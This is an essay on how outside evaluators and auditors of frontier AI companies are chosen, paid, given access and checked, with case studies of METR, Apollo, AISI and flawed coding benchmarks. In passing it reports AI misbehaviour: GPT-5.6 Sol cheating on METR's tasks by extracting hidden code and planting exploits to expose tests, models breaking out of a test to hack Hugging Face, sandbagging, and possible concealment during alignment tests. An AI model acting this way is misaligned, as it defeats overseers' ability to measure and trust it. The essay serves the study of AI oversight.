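Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but they too have tested OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Combined with a method for hijacking the agent, the flaws allowed an attack that worked about half the time.

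The forum essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* complains that outside evaluations have ended up helping the companies. The CAISI case fits that description, and it presumably made OpenAI's users safer. But an evaluator can do a good job of finding faults for a company to fix without telling the public whether the company's claims are true.

Money also limits what evaluators can test. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one tester says that properly checking whether a model can exploit unpublished software flaws would require buying information about such flaws. He says this costs $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw, and that he would be competing with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy it. A company told him its model could search the internet for the flaws instead.

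### What the contracts allow

Developers usually grant deep access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, as *Frontier AI Auditing* notes. OpenAI published extracts from its own contracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The assessor signs a non-disclosure agreement and needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Confidential information includes the terms of the contract and the assessor's own findings from unreleased models.

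OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, offers to pay all its assessors, some of whom decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. That may all be true in practice, but the extract on publication doesn't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing, so an assessor with an embarrassing finding has to rely on the company's goodwill.

Apollo got better terms a year later. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the announcements. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI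 formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". But under the agreement with Apollo, OpenAI selects the employees whom the assessors may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors may ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

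Staff may also hesitate to tell an outside evaluator something unwelcome. In October OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety, for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, current employees would have good reason to be cautious.

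Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) discusses these limits and argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what is investigated. The article discloses that its publisher is suing OpenAI. Its judgement seems too sweeping, since Apollo and METR can both publish conclusions that OpenAI dislikes. But the article also shows how limited time can affect an assessment. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

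Technical methods can remove some of the reasons for keeping evaluators out. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini inside a sealed computing environment that hid AVERI's questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. AVERI alone graded the answers, but it gave its report to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score.

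### Remedies and their weak points

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluation groups. Transluce's invitation to its launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from Transluce, AVERI, SecureBio, METR and RAND. The forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and openness. If enough evaluators insist on the same minimum, a developer can't easily find one that will accept less. But nobody can compel a company to use a member of the forum, and large consulting firms are entering the market. OpenAI has also published its own playbook for outside evaluations, so both evaluators and a company they evaluate are proposing rules.

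British ethical rules bar a financial audit firm from auditing a listed company that regularly provides more than 10% of the firm's fees. The limit for other clients is 15%. These limits would be hard to meet in AI because there are so few clients. An evaluator that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, in equal shares, would get about 17% of its income from each, exceeding both limits. To comply, it would need grants or other customers, such as banks or governments. The rule would also have to count free computing credits as income. ARC Prize, for example, receives such credits from AI laboratories.

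Cooling-off periods keep people from moving straight from a company to its auditor, or back. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends them in both directions. The argument is that an auditor who hopes to work at a company next year may go easy on it this year. But the people who understand these models best mostly gained that knowledge at the companies, and METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. A long waiting period could leave evaluators without experienced staff, while a short one would hardly change anyone's incentives.

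Rules against owning shares have a similar problem. Tech Policy Press points out that former employees of AI companies often can't sell their shares until a certain period has passed, so a strict ban would exclude people who have no way to comply yet. A fairer rule might let them evaluate other companies' models, though owning shares in one company also gives them a reason to be harsh on its rivals. Such rules can also miss larger financial interests, because an evaluator that holds no shares in a company may still hope that the company will buy it. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

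A pooled fund comes closest to the arrangement in Gujarat, because the company neither chooses the evaluator nor pays it directly. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose one in Tech Policy Press. Each leading developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they put at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, and an independent non-profit would choose and pay the assessors. Six such contributions would total $60 million to $300 million. Even the lower figure is more than four times what METR received in 2024. Anthropic has also said that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long run.

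If the fund were voluntary, its contributors would still have influence, because a developer that disliked a report could stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, should start the fund and provide the first money. A levy set by law would remove the threat of withdrawal, but a legislature would have to pass it. Neither version would give assessors access to a company that doesn't want them.

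Insurers might be able to solve that problem. Brundage told Kahn that they could require an audit before covering an AI company or a business that relies on AI. An insurer also has more reason to want a strict audit than the company being checked, because it pays for the damage if the auditor is too lenient. However, its interest is limited to the losses it has agreed to cover. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks are hard to insure because, unlike the risks from cars, they are global and systemic, and that insurance would help only with strong liability laws. Insurers also have a stake in how audits are designed. One of AVERI's donors, the AI Underwriting Company, writes standards that such audits would check.

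These remedies affect different parts of the relationship, and the Gujarat result suggests that adopting only the easiest ones would be a mistake. Share bans and cooling-off periods place almost no burden on the companies, and they leave the company free to choose its evaluator, set the scope of the evaluation and decline to renew the contract.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord has four layers of control: a company monitors its own models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports.

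The accord is voluntary. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it creates no penalties, puts no agency in charge, names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for what they must test. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop the standards themselves. According to CNA (2026), the White House said on 3 December that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026.

| Company | Outside evaluators announced | Who pays |
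|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Apollo, METR, Transluce, Goodfire | OpenAI offers payment to its assessors; METR takes none |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture; in talks with METR and other non-profits | Anthropic pays for Faculty's work; the non-profits plan to use their own money |

CNA's account of the December meeting names no auditor for Google, Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX. Anthropic chose Faculty as its auditor and is paying for the audit itself, citing the "importance and urgency of this work" and the lack of a settled funding system. That is reasonable for a first year, but it would be more reassuring if Anthropic also committed to a date for replacing this arrangement.

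OpenAI has the longer list of outside evaluators, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its statement that the agreements support its commitments under the accord. The accord's external auditor is supposed to find out whether a company's controls work as intended, and the agreements only partly match that role. Apollo's six researchers will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, which is close to the auditor's question. Transluce has six weeks to examine a set of OpenAI's own tests. METR will examine misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It may also assess the company's monitoring systems more broadly, which would fit the accord best, but METR and OpenAI have not yet agreed on the scope. Goodfire's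 main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, so its work looks more like consulting than auditing. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

The companies could borrow more from Gujarat without waiting for a law. Since they already plan to meet, they could pay into one fund and let its administrators match evaluators to companies. Choosing evaluators at random would make little sense with so few of them, because virologists might be assigned to investigate hacking. The administrators could also ask a second evaluator to repeat a random fifth of the tests without warning the first. This would be cheap for a benchmark. For a four-month investigation, where it would be expensive, a second team could instead reanalyse a sample of the same records. In the meantime, each company could publish who chose its auditor, what it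 paid in cash and credits, what share of the auditor's income that represents, and what the company can remove from the report.

The timetable makes this harder. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, a month after they are due to hire the auditors. An auditor hired on time may therefore have to agree on a fee and scope before knowing which standards the company's controls must meet. The company will also help write those standards.

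## What a certificate should say and who vouches for the certifier

The six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December, and each auditor will have to put a conclusion in writing. Readers will want to know how much of that conclusion the auditor checked and how much the auditor took on the company's word. That depends mostly on what the company lets the auditor see and do.

Auditors need more access to check some claims than others. To confirm that a model can do something, an auditor only has to watch it succeed under fair conditions. A hundred new questions of the same kind and an ordinary internet connection might be enough to check the chemistry company's 85%. Confirming that a model cannot do something is much harder, because a model may fail at a task it is able to do. It may refuse, need a better prompt or harness, or do badly on purpose, which researchers call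 sandbagging. Many safety claims are of this kind, such as the claim that a model gives no real help to someone building a biological weapon.

### Four kinds of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access to a model by depth. With black-box access, evaluators send inputs and read outputs, much as a customer does. A company can help them tell whether a model is refusing a task or can't do it by supplying a version trained without refusals, switching off its safety filters, or showing the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering).

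Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. Evaluators may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts on average. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it, while the log-probabilities would reveal it at once. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning as grey-box access, in which evaluators train the model further on their own data. This can bring out abilities that the model's refusals were hiding.

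White-box access lets evaluators read and change any of a model's internal signals and retrain the model towards any objective. They can then search directly for hidden behaviour that questioning the model might never trigger.

Outside-the-box access means information about how the company built, tested and deployed the model. Charnock and colleagues call this "model information" and include training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safeguards. It is important for checking ordinary launch claims because even an auditor with white-box access would struggle to tell whether the chemistry questions were in the training data, and could not tell how many versions the company had tried before announcing the best one.

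At the end of 2025, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have, and a select few got early or privileged access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo will have four months at OpenAI. A longer evaluation before launch has a drawback, though, because the company may keep changing the model and the evaluator may test a version that is never released.

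Companies also have good reasons for caution. Outsiders can work out parts of a model's architecture from its log-probabilities, and a version without refusals could help a dishonest evaluator attack computer systems. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks, for example by offering the deeper tools through an interface while keeping the model on their own servers. That seems plausible, though none of the five authors works for a company that would suffer from a leak.

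### The AI Assurance Levels

A reader who learns only that a company "passed an audit" cannot tell whether the auditor spent three weeks with the public product or three years inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and his co-authors, therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels grade how much confidence an audit supports, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

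| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal information about one system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | One evaluation organisation or a small team |
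| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents, staff interviews | Sloppy safety work; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company |
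| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Accredited lead auditors and specialists, probably with government involvement |

The paper's example conclusions become firmer at each level. An AAL-1 auditor might write that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor might write that the team reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that the company had followed its release procedure. At AAL-3 the auditor could vouch that the company had run no undisclosed training above an agreed size. At AAL-4 the auditor could confirm that the company had kept to agreed restrictions even if it had tried to cheat, the sort of assurance governments want from an arms control treaty.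 Headlines are likely to blur the difference between "found no evidence" and the much stronger "confirmed".

Brundage and his co-authors estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, with "very high uncertainty" about both figures. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. An AAL-1 audit would cost about as much as ARC Prize's twelve Astra runs would have cost at retail prices. These sums are small for the largest developers but not for a new one. Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leaders. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

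The AAL scale was designed for claims about safety and security, but it also works for claims about capability. Cherry-picking first appears in its "can detect" column at AAL-2, so an AAL-1 auditor asked to check Meta's Arena rating would probably have confirmed it and missed the 27 private variants. The auditor could ask Meta for a written list of every version it tried, but would have to take the list largely on trust.

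Several of the paper's many authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo, that could be hired for such audits, so they stand to gain if companies adopt the scheme. The cost estimates seem most worth checking with someone who doesn't sell audits.

### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that estimated the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a human, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

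The measurement went wrong because Sol cheated. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR published three estimates, each using a different way of scoring these attempts.

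| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy.

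*Frontier AI Auditing* lists what an audit report should contain: the scope, with any exclusions and the reasons for them; the assurance level; the conclusions and any reservations; the reasoning behind them; recommendations; and as much documentation as confidentiality allows. Readers will use METR's evaluation as a certificate, although METR did not present it as one, so it is fair to check it for what a certificate needs.

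| Item | What METR published |
|---|---|
| Version | The final checkpoint, and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards |
| Access | Both versions through an interface, with raw chain of thought; OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire |
| Testing time | Not given |
| Elicitation effort | METR's own harness and task suite, with no token budget or number of attempts |
| Basis for the conclusion | Partly benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities |
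| Withheld | Non-public information under a confidentiality agreement, with no list of what METR left out |
| Publisher's freedom | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text |
| Assurance level | None, but METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight" |
| Expiry | None |

The row on the basis for the conclusion is the most important. METR's own test did not produce a usable number, so the conclusion relies heavily on evidence from the company METR was evaluating. The conclusion may well be right, but on the scale in *Frontier AI Auditing* this looks like limited assurance. A reader who sees only "METR found that Sol would not automate AI research" will assume that more of the evidence is METR's own.

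METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was to check for confidential material, and it reports that it changed no conclusions or tone as a result. It also discloses, as few auditors do, that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

METR also took some comfort from Sol's misbehaviour, because OpenAI had noticed it, reported it and shared the incidents. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would have to ask whether the model had improved or had learned to hide its misbehaviour. Apollo had the same difficulty with Sol. In 16% of samples, Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a version of its predecessor, and Apollo could not tell whether Sol noticed less often or only wrote about it less. A cleaner result next time would therefore not automatically justify a more favourable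 certificate. METR thinks settling the matter requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which the usual pre-release testing does not provide.

OpenAI summarised METR's evaluation in one paragraph of its system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. It linked to the original and reported that METR did not consider the result robust, but left out the three estimates and its own right of approval. It also added its own theory that the cheating may reflect better instruction following and training for persistence. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that when a company publishes a summary, the auditor should attest that it is fair. METR might have been willing to attest to this one, but it would probably have asked OpenAI to mention its right of approval.

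Some of the missing items would be easy to add. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave the dates of its assessment window and stated that, except where noted, METR had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

### How a certificate expires

Brundage and his co-authors warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models, filters and tools. They propose that every certificate name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety configuration, and lapse when one of them changes materially.

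The UK institute's work on GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows how quickly a finding can go out of date. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks on average, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In six hours of expert effort, the institute also found a universal jailbreak, a method that generally defeats OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. On launch day, the institute's finding about hacking ability still held, but its finding about safeguards described a configuration that OpenAI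 had already replaced. A certificate therefore needs a separate expiry condition for each conclusion.

GPT-5.6 Sol had a less obvious version of the problem. In August, weeks after METR's evaluation, OpenAI published a document describing updates to GPT-5.6 and new safety tests of its own. METR's conclusion may still hold for the updated model, but readers can't tell from METR's text.

Having a certificate lapse at every change would be impractical, since companies constantly adjust filters and settings. There is also no agreement on how large a change should count. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests matching the check to the speed of change: a yearly or half-yearly review of a company's governance, a new review for each major release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of the live product's behaviour. A simple certificate could have a fixed end date and a short list of events that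 end it sooner.

Models that anyone can download are easier to certify, because the developer cannot alter a copy that the auditor has already saved. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the leading models. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, and CAISI did not need its permission to publish a different one. Part of the finding still expires, because the eight-month gap was measured in April and the leading models keep improving.

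### How database makers certify their scores

Computer companies had a similar problem in the 1980s. Vendors advertised how many transactions their systems could process per second, often using versions of a common test with the demanding parts removed. In 1988 a group of them founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), a non-profit that writes database benchmarks and controls how members publish the results. Its best-known test, TPC-C, simulates a wholesale supplier taking and delivering orders. Vendors must publish a price alongside their score, which is the number of new orders processed per minute.

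A vendor runs the test itself but must hire a council-certified auditor. The auditor checks that the run followed the written specification, which requires proof that completed transactions survive a power cut or disk failure. The vendor then publishes the auditor's letter and a full disclosure report detailed enough for an expert to rebuild the system. The result is under review for 60 days, during which rivals can challenge it before the council. The system must also be on sale within about six months. Under a similar rule, Meta could not have entered an experimental model on Arena unless it also planned to release it.

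The council also polices advertising. In 2009 it fined Oracle $10,000 for a newspaper advertisement that claimed a win over IBM without a published result to support it. The fine was trivial for a company of Oracle's size, but Oracle also had to stop running the advertisement.

The vendor pays the auditor, so the TPC has the conflict of interest found in most AI evaluations. Competitors help keep it in check, because they have the expertise to find mistakes, a strong motive to look, and a report that shows them where to look. Vendors still fitted products to the test. In 1993 the consultancy Standish Group accused Oracle of adding a database feature purely to raise its scores, and the council later banned such "benchmark specials". Full audits were also expensive, and the council eventually added simpler "express" benchmarks, for which a panel of members, rather than an auditor, can review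 a result.

AI testing could adopt the challenge period, the rule about products on sale and the control over advertising without much trouble. AI models are released so often that sixty days is a long wait, but the rules could let a company announce a score on launch day if it labeled the score "under review". Full disclosure would be harder to adopt. Database tests are public, and a vendor gains little by knowing the workload in advance if the rules ban optimizations that help only on the test. AI tests depend on secret questions, so a report detailed enough for rivals to repeat the test would reveal the questions and spoil it. A small panel bound to confidentiality could examine the questions instead, though it would have less motive than a competitor to find mistakes. It would also be much harder for a panel to settle whether a model is "expert level" than whether a system processed a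 given number of orders.

### Accrediting and inspecting the evaluators

Anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation programme with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation by having qualified staff and quality controls. People without the qualification could still do technical work under supervision.

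Accreditation checks an auditor's competence before the work begins, so someone also has to inspect the work afterwards. In US financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does this. Congress created it in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. It sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. Brundage and his co-authors want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, run as a non-profit that can pay better than a government agency. Governments would approve its standards, and it could revoke accreditation. They suggest it might ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access, much like the surprise back-checks on pollution readings in Gujarat.

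The accounting board's record shows both why such a body is useful and how it can fail. In its 2023 inspections, its staff found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in about 46% of the audits reviewed. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the board picks many audits that look risky. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million, partly because its staff had obtained leaked lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect and had tidied up the files. Inspection lists, like holdout sets, have to stay secret so that those being tested can't prepare for the specific test.

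A government can also license verifiers without creating a new board, as California does under SB 813. A licence is valuable if the state is willing to withdraw it. If several licensed verifiers compete for the same few developers, each has a reason to be the easiest to satisfy, and a licence might make a lenient certificate look more respectable. *Frontier AI Auditing* especially cautions against offering developers broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors.

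Governments have so far agreed more on how to evaluate AI than on who should supervise the evaluators. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the UK, the EU and Japan, published best practice for third-party evaluators. Under it, evaluators should write down what they intend to measure before they start, check automated grading against human judgement on a sample of answers, and record every change to their prompts and the reason for it. An overseer could inspect evaluators against these points. But the document covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out how to interpret results, how to test AI agents on long tasks, and how to attack safeguards, so METR's evaluation of Sol and the UK institute's jailbreak search both fall largely outside it. It is also only guidance, and evaluators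 hold no licence that could be revoked if they ignore it.

The members had met in San Diego in 2025 to find out where they agreed. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records agreement that report templates are useful and that non-specialists should be able to understand the headline findings. The members could not agree on how flexible a template should be or how much evaluators should disclose about dangerous abilities.

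### Objections to certifying the certifiers

Critics of audit schemes often predict box-ticking, in which auditors complete a checklist to protect themselves and companies learn to satisfy it. Standards also tend to take years to revise, while AI models change within months, so a detailed checklist would soon be out of date. Brundage and his co-authors acknowledge the danger and propose fixed goals with flexible methods. But flexible standards can be vague, which lets a company shop for the auditor who reads them most generously. Gujarat's certified, rule-bound auditors were unreliable too, so box-ticking is a strong objection to accreditation on its own. It is a weaker objection to surprise re-testing, which catches an auditor who completed every form but got the wrong answer.

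Capture means that the overseer comes to serve the people it oversees. To guard against capture by the industry, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that people from outside both AI companies and audit firms hold a significant share of the board's seats. Governments can capture an overseer too. When CAISI published its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, a NIST announcement quoted Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI's earlier agreements with developers were renegotiated to fit the department's directives. This doesn't show that CAISI's measurements are wrong, and anybody can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the tests. But a Chinese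 developer would have little reason to trust a certificate from such a body, just as an American developer would doubt one from Beijing. The proposed remedy is a board whose members several governments appoint and remove. That would help among allies, but China does not belong to the international network, so a board that grew out of it would start without one of the two leading AI powers.

A shortage of qualified auditors may be the main constraint in the short run. Accreditation raises the requirements for auditors when there are already too few, and an inspectorate would need the same experts. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests training professors and graduate students for part-time audit work, which seems sensible for running tests but less so for judging whether a company is hiding something. Liability could reduce the supply of auditors further, because an audit firm is usually far smaller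 than the developer it examines. A lawsuit over one bad certificate could ruin the firm, so it may turn down the riskiest systems. The paper proposes legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, narrow enough that someone is still liable when things go wrong.

Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. An audit is useful mostly because it draws on information the public cannot see, and some of that information, such as test questions about making pathogens more dangerous, should stay secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* would give the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and a standard summary to everyone else. Outsiders would then be trusting the auditor instead of the company, which is an improvement only if somebody outside both can read the full report. That inspector could also check whether a redaction had changed the meaning of a conclusion. Until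 such an inspector exists, readers have only the auditor's own assurance, like METR's one-sentence statement about redactions in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

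## Correcting, replacing and retiring a benchmark

A certificate can also go out of date when someone finds a fault in the test behind it. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems. In July OpenAI withdrew its support for a coding benchmark that it had been recommending to the industry since February. The people who make these decisions often have a model in the ranking or sell to someone who does, so readers need to know who made a decision as well as whether it was right.

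### Why tests need revising

Some benchmarks have wrong answers in the key, which lowers scores because models lose points for correct answers. Others have faulty graders, which lower scores if they are too strict and raise them if they are too weak. Coding benchmarks usually grade a model's work by running hidden tests, which are small programs that check whether the changed code behaves as it should. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a task whose hidden tests were too strict because they required a warning with the exact wording that the original programmers had settled on in a discussion the model could not see.

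Contamination also raises scores unevenly, because companies train on different data. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the top, so most of the remaining differences come from luck and faulty questions.

A developer has reason to report faulty questions that mark its own model wrong, and its rivals have reason to report contamination that raises its score. Hardly anyone gains by reporting a weak grader, because it gives every developer undeserved points. A benchmark that relies on developers for corrections will therefore probably become easier over time.

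The owner of a faulty benchmark can correct, replace or retire it. A developer that doesn't own the benchmark can stop reporting scores on it and urge others to stop, which may have much the same effect as retiring it if the developer is large enough.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch (a proposed code change). Hidden tests from the original fix check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Companies soon quoted SWE-bench Verified scores in most of their launch announcements.

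By February 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

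They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82. In 49 of these, the hidden tests required one particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a working fix with a different function name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for things the task did not specify. One of these tasks came from a patch that fixed three bugs, but the task described only one. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

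If nobody could fairly pass those 82 tasks, a perfect programmer would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best model scored 80.9%, or about 404 tasks, which leaves only about 14 to gain. By this estimate, the leading models had nearly reached the highest fair score, and the 6-point gain of the previous six months was much smaller than the 16 points that faulty tasks had put out of reach.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that OpenAI audited. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported it as the share of the whole benchmark, which would put the highest fair score near 41% and make a score of 80.9% very hard to explain. The audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Those tasks are unlikely to have overly strict tests, but weak tests there would be easy to miss because nearly every attempt passes.

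A model that has memorized the answers can score above the fair ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task never explicitly asked for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. If all 31 were among the 82 flawed tasks, as seems likely, a perfect programmer who remembered the same answers could score about 90%.

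To see how far this went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, for up to 15 rounds, trying different ways to draw out details of the original fix. All three models could reproduce some fixes or task descriptions word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro until a better benchmark was available.

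### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Pro looked like a sensible replacement. When it launched, the best models scored about 23%. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 731 public tasks, 276 from private company code and 858 that Scale withholds. Scale's engineers wrote a list of requirements for each task so that models would not have to guess. They also chose public projects whose licences make them risky to train on. OpenAI ran its contamination check on Pro and found fewer signs of contamination, and no model could recite a whole fix.

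But a blogger who checked 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks found them worse than those in Verified. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted the day after OpenAI's recommendation, describes many tests that barely checked the requested feature. In another task, the original programmers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" do the same as "is one of". The hidden tests required the same mistake, so a model that got the operator right would fail. The blogger had Claude's help but far fewer resources than OpenAI, so OpenAI could probably have found these problems before recommending the test.

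OpenAI took four and a half months to do so. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July 2026, the day before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains the audit. An automated filter examined the instructions, hidden tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Two reviews of those tasks then ran in parallel. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task, forming their own view before seeing the filter's analysis.

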